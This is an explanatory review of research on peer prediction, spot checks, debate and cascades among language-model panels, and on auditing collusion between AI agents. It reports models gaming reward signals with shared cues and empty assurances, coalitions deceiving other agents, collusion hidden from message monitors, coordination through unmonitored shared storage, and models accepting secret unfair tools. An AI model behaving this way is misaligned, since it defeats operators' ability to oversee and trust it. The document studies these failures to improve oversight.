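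Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used a similar score to train three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The training used no labels and raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 2.2 to 4.3 points. The models read earlier answers before responding, and the score only sets how strongly each model trains on its own answer. The gains are therefore little evidence that peer prediction makes models honest.

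### When a shared cue pays more than the truth

Suppose half of the claims are true, and two models independently judge each claim with 80% accuracy. They agree 68% of the time. When they agree, the source gains log2(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 bits, and when they disagree, it loses 0.64 bits. Its average score is 0.68 × 0.44 − 0.32 × 0.64, or about 0.10 bits.

Now suppose both models approve a claim whenever it has an even number of words. This cue is unrelated to the truth, but the models always agree, so the source's answer raises the target's probability from 0.5 to 1 and scores one bit. The reward is ten times higher than before, even though the answers are right only half the time. If each model independently departs from the cue on 10% of claims, their answers still share 0.32 bits of information.

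Neither model can score higher by switching back to honest answers alone, because an honest answer doesn't help predict an answer based on word counts. Correlated agreement has the same weakness. Models that follow the cue agree on every claim and would match 50% of the time across different claims, so they score 0.50, while honest models score only 0.18.

The proof that honesty pays best relies on a result called the data-processing inequality. If X and Y are two models' findings, I(X; Y) is their mutual information and f is any way of altering X, then

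I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A model therefore cannot raise its expected score by distorting its finding, adding noise to it or withholding part of it. But this applies only to reports that the model derives from X. In the proof by Qiu and colleagues, a deceptive answer is always a function of the model's own honest answer. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), the standard theoretical model in this field has the same restriction, since a strategy turns one signal per task into a report.

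A model that notices the word count has a second signal, Z, which it can report without using X. Treating X and Z together as the model's finding does not solve the problem, because the inequality then implies only that no report beats revealing both, which would be worth 1.10 bits in the example. It doesn't imply that reporting X alone beats reporting Z alone, and a yes/no answer can't reveal both.

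Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, acknowledge this limit, noting that the guarantee can fail when agents add "shared but unhelpful overlap". Their method asks a model whether two texts come from the same source. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts by making four superficial changes, such as adding padding or short codes. All four raised the mutual-information score without adding useful information. After the changes, the method still separated faithful summaries from problematic ones with an AUROC of at least 0.71, compared with at most 0.67 for a model judge that could see the original post. But Robertson and Koyejo didn't test agents that deliberately add overlap to raise their scores.

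Training can also produce meaningless patterns without any coordination between models. *UpSkill* (2026) rewarded a single model for making its output depend on a label in its input, which is another form of mutual information. The paper reports that training runs often collapsed because the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each label.

### Collusion

Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover only participants that deceive on their own, and that collusion needs further research. A coalition can exploit the same weakness that a shared cue does by agreeing on a private rule. Suppose two members of a panel follow such a rule while the others honestly report independent findings that are 80% accurate. Once the expert has learned that the pair always match, each colluder earns 1 bit from its partner and nothing from the honest models. Each honest model earns 0.096 bits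 from every other honest model. The colluders therefore outscore the honest models on any panel of up to 13 models.

Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B were deceptive. With a 7B expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, the deceptive models scored higher. With a 0.36B expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

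They also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty scored higher overall for every mix of participants. This is encouraging, but the deceptive models only had instructions to give convincing false answers and had not agreed on which ones to give, as a real coalition could.

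### Spot checks as an incentive

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied the problem in classes where students grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length and formatting at a glance. Graders who all rely on formatting will agree with each other, whether or not the formatting reflects the essay's quality.

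They prove that when graders have access to such low-effort signals, no peer-prediction method that works without knowing how the signals are distributed can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward. If graders could report either of two signals in equilibrium, one must earn at least as much reward as the other. The operator may want the one that earns less, and the reports alone do not show which signal they came from. If the signal the operator wants also takes effort to obtain, there are always cases in which every grader would be better off reporting the low-effort one.

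An operator who can check some items can reward graders for matching a trusted evaluation on those items. For each remaining item, Gao and colleagues compare paying a fixed amount with using peer prediction. They prove that the fixed payment never needs more spot checks than peer prediction, under conditions that all the suitable published methods they knew of meet. The fixed payment also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is then each grader's best choice whatever the others do.

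The earlier example shows why. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer on a checked item, and we subtract 0.03 per item for the effort of honest work. An honest model is right 80% of the time, and one that follows the cue is right 50%. If the reward for unchecked items is fixed, honest work does at least as well as following the cue when the operator checks at least 10% of items, because 0.8p − 0.03 is then at least 0.5p, where p is the share checked.

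If the operator instead pays for unchecked items by peer prediction, at 1 per bit, a group that follows the cue earns 1 on each of them and an honest group earns 0.10. The operator must then check 78% of items before the group earns more by being honest, because the spot checks have to outweigh the extra payment for following the cue. Cutting the peer-prediction payments to a tenth lowers this share to 31%, but no positive payment brings it below 10%.

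Experiments with people have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which participants reported honestly under peer prediction, and one in which participants coordinated on uninformative answers. They also report that a peer-grading system based on spot checks worked well in a large class over three years.

### Replies to the spot-check result

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that the result depends on a fixed payment for each checked item, because an operator can raise the reward and check fewer items. In the example, doubling the reward lowers the share of items that must be checked from 10% to 5% with fixed payments for unchecked items, and from 78% to 62% with peer prediction. Spot checks alone therefore still need fewer checks than peer prediction when a strong shared cue exists.

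An alternative measure, spot-check equivalence, is the share of items an operator would have to check to motivate participants as well as a given peer-prediction method does. In a simulation with 50 participants who each labelled 50 items, methods based on mutual information motivated participants as well as checking slightly less than half the items would. Two simpler methods based on agreement did as well as checking more than 60%.

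In the simulation, however, participants who made less effort made more random errors, independently of one another, so they had no cue to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues argue that Gao et al. effectively assume a spot-check equivalence of zero, because in their theorem reporting the low-effort signal already earns a higher reward than honesty before any checks. But Xu and colleagues accept that Gao et al.'s criticism could still be very strong, since low-effort signals are common. For example, it's easier to judge whether a model's response sounds authoritative than whether it's true.

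Hierarchical methods address the low-effort signal. Kong and Schoenebeck's method (2018) assumes that participants who make more effort can also see what the less diligent ones see. It rewards the diligent participants for predicting the low-effort answers, so they can earn that reward without giving up their own findings. De Alfaro and colleagues' method (2015) arranges graders in a tree. The operator checks the top layer against trusted grades and uses peer prediction for the layers below, so honesty at the top gives graders in each lower layer an incentive to be honest. Every grader has to know which layer it is in.

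An operator who can identify the low-effort signal can also remove it from the score. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for human labellers who might copy answers from a language model. The operator asks a model the same questions, groups the questions by the model's answers, and rewards only the agreement that remains within each group. In the word-count example, models that follow the cue give the same answer to every claim in a group, so they now share 0 bits, while the honest models still share 0.10 bits.

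Zhang and colleagues replaced some human labellers in real datasets with simulated cheaters, including some that copied GPT-4. On a dataset of preferences between model responses, their method separated cheaters from human labellers with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for ordinary correlated agreement. On three offensive-comment labelling tasks, the gains were only 0.01 to 0.02.

The method works less well if the operator's sample captures only part of the low-effort signal. Answers from the same language model remained correlated even after Zhang and colleagues accounted for another sample from that model. They prove that this remaining correlation can make it profitable to mix the low-effort signal with honest findings. If the whole panel consists of models, the operator also may not know which of their shared habits to remove.

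### Spot checks in model training

Some evidence suggests that a few true answers can also stabilise AI training, though it comes from model judges, not peer prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4B model on school mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that a judge, initially the same model, assigned to "yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed with longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

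Averaging the verdicts of four judges from different model families did not prevent the collapse, because the trained model found phrases that most of them accepted. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given the true answer for 10% of the problems, and fell only slightly when it was given the true answer for 1%. The judge was learning along with the model it judged, so the true answers may have improved its judgement as well as correcting the reward.

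*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies occasional audits to a different problem, in which agents compete for a limited number of places by reporting their own relevance. A payment based on the audits makes an agent lose more when its misreporting changes who is selected.

Spot checks encourage honest answers only if a model can't tell which items the operator will check. A model that can tell may answer those items honestly and follow the cue on the rest. The risk is especially high for items the operator can't verify, because a model may learn that nobody checks that kind of question.

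## What happens when models read each other's answers

Peer prediction requires each model to answer on its own. But in many systems, models read each other's answers and revise their own before the final vote. This can correct mistakes, but it also makes each answer depend on the others, even if the models shared no flaws to begin with.

### Information cascades

Suppose ten models check a claim one after another, and the claim is as likely to be true as false. Each model first examines the claim alone and reaches a finding that has an independent 80% chance of being right. It then reads the earlier verdicts, but not the findings behind them, and gives the verdict that the combined evidence favours. If the evidence is balanced, it goes by its own finding.

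The first model's verdict matches its finding. So does the second's, since a conflicting finding would exactly balance the first verdict. If both approve, the odds that the claim is true are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. If the third model then finds a flaw, the odds fall to 4 to 1, which still favours the claim, so it approves anyway. Because it would have approved whatever it found, its verdict gives the fourth model no new evidence. The fourth and all later models are therefore in the same position and also approve whatever they find. The ten approvals together multiply the odds by 16, the same as two independent approvals, whereas ten independent approvals would multiply them by about a million.

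If the first two verdicts conflict, they cancel out, and the third model is in the same position as the first. Models start copying as soon as one verdict is two votes ahead. In 4% of cases the first two models are both wrong, and then all ten give the wrong verdict. Ten independent models would all be wrong about once in ten million claims.

Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) presents a version in which a participant with balanced evidence tosses a coin, which makes the second approval weaker evidence. Two approvals then multiply the odds by only 6, which still outweighs the third model's finding. The eventual consensus is right 86% of the time.

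Each model in the example gives the verdict most likely to be right, but from the third model on, the verdicts no longer show what the models found. If the first model is even slightly more accurate than the rest, and they know it, the second model already follows it, as do the rest, and the whole panel relies on one finding. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which limits this effect.

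*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a well-known experiment with people, to look for cascades among language models. Each agent picked four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had. These counts shifted the recommendations of all 13 models tested. When the list also put the most popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents were a better predictor of a song's later popularity than its appeal to agents who saw no counts.

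In the original experiment, people's choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 runs. The models showed no consistent correction, although more capable models herded less. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs, while the models only read the lyrics. Song recommendations also have no correct answer, so the experiment measures herding rather than error.

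### Counting one source several times

A model can also give evidence too much weight when the evidence reaches it by several routes. Suppose model A checks a claim and approves it, which justifies multiplying the odds that the claim is true by 4. Models B and C repeat A's verdict without checking, and model D reads all three. If D treats the approvals as independent, it multiplies the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4) instead of 4.

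Two models can produce the same error by passing answers back and forth. Model A starts with odds of 4 to 1, and model B, which has no evidence of its own, adopts them. If A then treats B's answer as new evidence, A's odds rise to 16 to 1. B reads this and multiplies its own 4 by 16, giving 64 to 1. The odds keep rising with each message, although neither model has added new evidence.

Collecting every model's answer before any exchange prevents this. The operator can count these first answers as the votes and still let the models discuss the question afterwards. In the cascade example, this would recover all ten findings. It would not remove errors that the models share from training.

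When models exchange messages, they can pass on evidence instead of verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if participants can see each other's private evidence, the group's belief converges to the truth as the group grows. The recipient of a message such as "line 40 does not check the input's length" can also check whether it is true. If two models report this problem, the recipient can see that both reports describe the same flaw.

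The system can also record which model made each claim, what that model had read beforehand, and whether the claim rests on a test, a document or another model's message. D could then trace all three approvals to A and count them as one. The system should keep this record itself, because a model could misreport its sources.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again, usually for a few rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this with a majority vote on the first answers. Each panel had five copies of the same model. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

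| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every model reads all answers | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds, every model reads all answers | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds through a central model | 65.5% | 60.9% |

For Qwen, much of the gap between the vote and the two-round debate comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods tied at about 73%. For Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

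Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a simple model of belief. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it reads that answer. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers they read are right. The new weights are then 6 and 4, and the chance of a correct answer is still 60%. A single debate can move agents toward or away from the right answer, but their average chance of answering correctly stays the same.

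As agents debate, their answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. If five models are each right 80% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If debate makes them all agree without raising their average accuracy, that figure falls to 80%.

The result depends on agents being equally easy to persuade of right and wrong answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the first vote under other conditions, including that a correct answer is present at the start. When Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers, Qwen's accuracy rose to about 83%. Two practical versions steered agents toward the majority's answer instead and reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

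### How often models switch to a wrong answer

A model may change its answer during a debate because it was asked to reconsider, not because of the other models' answers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 questions to five copies of GPT-4o and studied those on which the copies disagreed. Copies that were asked to reconsider without seeing the other answers changed 37% of their answers.

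When the model had reconsidered an answer and kept it, it still switched to another copy's answer 29% of the time after seeing the others' answers without their reasoning. Of these 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The model switched to a wrong answer in about one in five of the cases where it had kept a correct one after reconsidering.

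The number of correct peers mattered a great deal. In a separate test with constructed answers from four peers, GPT-4o was right 14% of the time when one peer was right and 89% of the time when three were. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found a similar pattern on logic puzzles. Agents rarely overturned a wrong consensus, but these reversals contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change.

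Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote of GPT-4o copies was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.4% after the copies read each other's reasoning. Asking each copy to reconsider on its own also gave 77.4%, and the exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process).

Debate can also make models agree more often on wrong answers, even while it improves accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, each in panels of three copies. Debate raised accuracy over the first vote by about one percentage point for two models and by a statistically inconclusive half point for the third. Debating copies agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than copies that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. On questions where the copies had first disagreed, the three debaters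 had an effective number of votes between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that worked alone.

The debaters' written explanations are weak evidence that they checked the question again. Batra and colleagues forced models to answer immediately after reading the other answers, before they wrote any reasoning. Of the answers that changed during debate, 49% to 65% had already changed at this point.

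### When discussion helps

Discussion has more to offer when models hold different information. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out when a correct minority can win over a wrong majority. Their model has three rates:

- c, the withholding rate, is how often a model states the majority's answer when its own private answer is different.
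- a, the internalisation rate, is how often a model that does so also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- γ, the net correction rate, measures how much more often open disagreement moves models toward the right answer than away from it.

When almost every model is wrong, each round multiplies the share with the right answer by

1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The minority grows if this is above 1, which requires c to be below

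c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, c* is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 27% a round if the withholding rate is 30%, and shrinks by 17% a round if the rate is 70%.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on tasks where each agent had only some of the clues. They measured a model's private answer by asking it the same question separately and telling it that nobody would see the reply. As the theory predicts, discussion improved less on the first vote as c rose above c*. The pattern also held on two of three other benchmarks. Models withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

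Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, withheld their answers less often. But they privately adopted the majority's answer more often, and they tended to share only clues that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion. Sharing evidence therefore helps less if models choose what to share. An operator could require every model to list all its clues before recommending an answer.

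The theory underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start. It tracks only whether answers are right, so it misses recoveries that happen because someone shares a decisive clue.

### Group size

In the jury theorem, adding competent independent voters makes the majority more accurate. When models influence each other, a larger group may instead be more certain to settle on one particular answer, whether or not its members preferred it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed this with a coordination game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Each turn, two randomly chosen agents pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five turns. To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues first recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible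 memory.

They tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social meanings. Interaction sometimes strengthened the preference that a single agent had at the start. In other cases it created a preference where there had been none. A single GPT-4o agent had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
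|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

In small groups, a few chance matches early on can decide which word the group settles on. In larger groups, chance matches average out, and the result depends on how agents respond to their memories. Those responses can favour a different word from the one agents pick at the start. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on a small group may therefore miss a bias that appears in a large one.

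These figures do not carry over directly to panels that check facts, because the game rewards matching and has no correct answer, and every group used copies of one model. Testing a single agent can still be useful if the test includes what it would see in the group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) used one agent's responses to predict how posts spread through networks of agents, but this worked only when the measurements included how many of the agent's contacts had shared the post.

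### How models weight sources when left to themselves

An operator can calculate weights from each model's record of accuracy, but models that read each other's messages also apply their own weights. Batra and colleagues measured this by relabelling another agent's answer as the reading model's own earlier answer, without changing the text. The odds that the model would choose that answer over the alternative rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

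The prompt's description of the other agent also varied. Changing its track record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of a model adopting its answer by 1.8 to 6.7. Changing its status from an ordinary member of the public to a professor multiplied them by 1.0 to 2.2. Giving more weight to track record than to status is sensible, but the descriptions were invented, so a false claim of reliability could have the same effect as a true one.

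The effect of a source can also depend on the argument attributed to it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports an experiment that attributed identical political arguments to different organisations and asked models to rate each argument's strength from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. A general preference for one group would have produced the same gap for both arguments.

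Loi suggests that the ratings depend partly on whether the argument fits the source's expected position. In some written evaluations, models doubted that the source would have made the argument and seemed to rate it lower for that reason. But the experiment did not separate this from other explanations, such as how familiar each group was, and GPT-4o showed no sizeable effect.

### Should a model ignore who is speaking?

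One response, which Loi calls the Platonic approach, is to require models to judge every argument on its content alone. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the author's name can only distract a reader who can check the proof. A model that ignores names also can't be misled by a false one, and the rule is easy to audit because swapping the names should leave the rating unchanged.

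Loi accepts this for claims that the reader can verify but argues that models mostly deal with testimony, which they cannot check directly. The source is then part of the evidence. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is harmful, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against the executive's interests. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of a report depends on how often that source would make the report if it were false.

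The alternative, which Loi calls Liberal, allows models to consider the source under explicit rules that others can challenge and revise. The rules must be ones that "could not be reasonably rejected" by people who want inquiry to stay cooperative and self-correcting. The eight proposed principles include stating the reasons for a judgement, recording where claims came from, and giving the same judgement when only the framing changes. A model should also separate three judgements: how strong the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. For example, it should not rate an argument as weak just because CODEPINK seems unlikely to have written it.

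Loi argues that nobody can list in advance the rules for weighing statements against the speaker's interest, because how much the speaker stands to lose varies too much between situations. This answers a possible defence of the Platonic approach, that fixed rules can cover testimony too, for example by giving extra credit to any such statement. But using principles instead of fixed rules makes bias harder to detect, because two systems can follow the same principles and still reach different judgements. A model's idea of what a group would normally say may also come from stereotypes, so Loi requires the model to rely on documented positions. Nobody has yet shown that a model can follow these principles reliably.

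If one model on a panel sends another a proof or a failing test, the system can remove the sender's name, since the reader can check the evidence itself. If the sender only reports that it ran the tests and they passed, the reader needs information about how reliable the sender is. In both cases the operator should keep a record of the names to tell whether two matching reports came from the same source.

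### Training models to judge their peers

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge other agents by their past answers. In a simpler set-up they tried first, a model saw two peers' answers to five earlier questions and to a new one. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. After ordinary training, which rewarded only correct final answers, the models largely ignored the history. When the researchers swapped which peer was right on the new question, accuracy barely changed in most tests, so the models must have been judging the new answers directly.

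The models' accuracy also depended heavily on how useful their peers were. Qwen2.5-3B solved 86.5% of mathematics problems when it could read both peers' reasoning, but only 48.7% when both peers were wrong. After similar training without peers, it solved 64.9%.

Epistemic Context Learning divides the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history. It writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one.
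2. The model sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers to it, but not the history. It then gives its own answer.

In the full version, training rewards the model for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second. Separating the stages matters because a model that sees everything at once can guess the reliable peer from the new answers. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming the reliable peer without separating the stages, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% on mathematics problems where peers gave only their answers. With both stages, it rose to 81.1%.

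The main tests used four peers, at least one of them strong. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B scored 55.0% alone, 42.5% when it read the peers' answers without their history, and 70.0% with the two-stage method. In another test, three of the four peers gave deliberately wrong answers with plausible reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 90.0%, against 81.1% for an untrained model about eight times its size that had no history. Larger models often benefited from the two-stage method without training. Small differences mean little because the science set had only 40 questions, each worth 2.5 points, and the general-knowledge set had only 90.

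The method can fail when a reliable peer becomes unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' reliability after the history ended, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. A peer could exploit this by answering honestly until others rely on it. The method also helps little when the best peer resembles the model reading its answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gained little from a panel whose strongest member was Gemini 3 Flash, probably because its answers gave them little new information.

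The experiments also made it easier to learn which peers were reliable than it may be in practice. Every panel included a strong peer, and training required knowing which one it was. The history contained past questions and answers but no answer key, so the model had to work out which peers had been right. If all the peers share a misconception with the model that judges them, it will mistake their wrong answers for a good record.

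## Detecting collusion from messages and actions

When models exchange messages, an operator can examine what they wrote and did as well as how they voted. To recognise collusion, the operator needs a baseline, an estimate of how honest models would have behaved on the same task. Five coding agents that approve 95% of one another's patches look suspicious if honest reviewers would approve 60% of those patches, but not if they would approve 94%. The operator can sometimes calculate the baseline from the rules of the task, and can otherwise estimate it by running the same models without the means to collude.

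### Regret and coalition advantage

Nakamura and colleagues use both kinds of baseline in Colosseum, their framework for auditing collusion. They write each joint task as a distributed constraint optimization problem. This is a list of agents, the choices each agent controls, the options for each choice, and rules that score combinations of choices. The agents' assigned goal is to make the total score as high as possible. Because the rules are explicit, a program can work out what any other combination of choices would have scored without running the agents again. The audit then has four steps:

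1. Find the highest total the agents could have reached together.
2. Subtract the total they actually reached. The difference is the overall regret.
3. For each agent, find the highest reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice, and subtract the reward it did earn. This is the agent's own regret.
4. Subtract the coalition members' average regret from the other agents' average regret. The result is the coalition advantage.

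For example, suppose agents A, B and C each pick one of four tasks, and two agents that pick the same task both earn nothing. Their rewards are:

| Agent | Build | Test | Write docs | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The best plan is for A to build, B to review and C to test, for a total reward of 19. But A would rather test. A and B form a coalition, and B falsely tells C that B will build. C believes that only docs and review are free, so it writes docs. The rewards are then 6 for A, 5 for B and 3 for C, a total of 14, so the overall regret is 19 − 14 = 5. Neither A nor B could have earned more by switching, so their regret is 0. C could have earned 7 by building, so its regret is 4. The coalition advantage is 4 − 0 = 4.

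The numbers would be the same if nobody had lied and C had misjudged the tasks. Regret measures the result, not its cause, so a single run can't establish collusion. Coalition advantage can also be zero even when a coalition gains. If A claims the test task first and C responds by building, the total is 18. No agent could then do better by switching alone, so the advantage is 0, although A has gained one point and C has lost two compared with the best plan. The loss appears only in the overall regret, which is 1.

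### What happens when two agents get a private channel

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models on tasks of this type. They compared groups whose agents all shared one public channel with groups in which two randomly chosen agents also had a private one. In one version, the instructions did not suggest collusion. In the other, they told the two agents that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. A judge model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many models had higher results with a private channel than without one.

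| Change | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The advantage rose with the private channel for 11 of the 19 models, which is weak evidence that agents collude without instructions. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The average increase across all 19 models was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no effect.

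The judge's average score rose reliably, by 0.51 points (0.35 to 0.71). But on the simplest of the judge's three scales, a score of 1 means "very weak hints" of collusion and 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and suggested that its partner avoid duplicating it, which an operator would probably welcome. Nakamura and colleagues also note that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate. Giving two agents a second public channel would help separate the two effects.

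### Why messages and actions need separate measures

Some coalitions plan to collude but don't carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". For example, agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct had instructions to collude but gained little from it. They failed to take better options that were available, and letting them choose before the other agents made no significant difference. A monitor that read only their messages would have overestimated the harm.

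The opposite case is hidden collusion, in which the coalition gains from its actions while a reader of its messages finds little wrong. The best example is GPT-4.1-mini, which Nakamura and colleagues studied in more depth. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 but raised the judge's score by only 0.13 out of 5. The researchers chose this model because its advantage had already looked high, so the true effect may be smaller.

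Across the 19 models, the rise in the judge's score was not clearly related to the rise in coalition advantage (the correlation was −0.24 without instructions to collude, and not statistically significant). An operator therefore can't substitute one measure for the other. Averaging them would also hide whether a coalition colluded only in its messages or only in its actions, and these cases call for different responses.

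Detecting collusion from actions also requires more than one measure. Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions in a simulated hospital different goals. When coalitions that included the agent distributing supplies tried to enrich themselves, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest agents, but the coalition usually had an advantage over the others. When these coalitions tried to damage the hospital's total, even at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. A monitor that tracked only the total would have caught the sabotage but missed the self-enrichment.

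A judge that reads messages also has limits. Three people rated 36 of the transcripts, and the judge's ranking correlated at 0.67 with their median rating when the question was whether collusion had occurred. The correlation fell to about 0.4 on two more specific questions about manipulating other agents. The human raters also disagreed more on those questions, and the judge matched their consensus about as well as an individual rater did.

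Messages sometimes contain little evidence of collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studied simulated committees with a secret coalition and found that in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the coalition's choice before the vote. Messages can also carry information hidden from a reader of the text, and agents may communicate in places that nobody monitors. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with related tasks coordinated through a shared storage area, although nobody had told them it was shared or asked them to work together. The paper also reports that in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents used a cache for software packages as a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

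### Accepting a secret tool and using it

An operator may want to know whether a model is willing to collude before it has the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models secret tools that would give them an advantage in two four-player games. One tool was a private channel to another player, and the other was a set of strategic hints for the pair. A model could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

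The standard offer described each tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer.

Zeng and Rudzicz then changed the description in five ways without changing the tool. They used neutral wording, removed the statement that the game's designer was making the offer, removed only the label "unfair", raised ethical concerns, or raised those concerns and warned of penalties. With neutral wording, both models that had refused now accepted at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the description raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16% of the time. A refusal therefore shows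 how a model responds to one description of a tool, and someone who wants models to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair.

Accepting the standard offer may not count as collusion, because collusion requires a goal that the operator would not approve, and a model could reasonably take an offer from the game's designer as permission. But permission can't explain most of the result, since eight of the ten models that had accepted the channel still did so at least 96% of the time without any mention of the designer. The instruction to maximise points mattered for some models. Removing it cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14%, though the model still always accepted the channel.

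Accepting an offer of hints also doesn't always lead to an active alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 3% of its offers led to an active alliance, because it nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner and Claude refused. One model that refuses can therefore prevent many alliances, at least when the others choose it as their partner.

Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to see what models do with an active tool. In *Liar's Bar*, players put cards face down and say what they are, and only the next player can challenge the claim. Without a secret tool, the players who would form the alliance made a challenge 97.6% of the time. With a private channel, they did so 30.7% of the time, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About 74% of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.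 The messages and actions both suggest collusion, and a monitor that couldn't read the messages could still have noticed the drop in challenges. These games don't show how the larger models would have used the tools.

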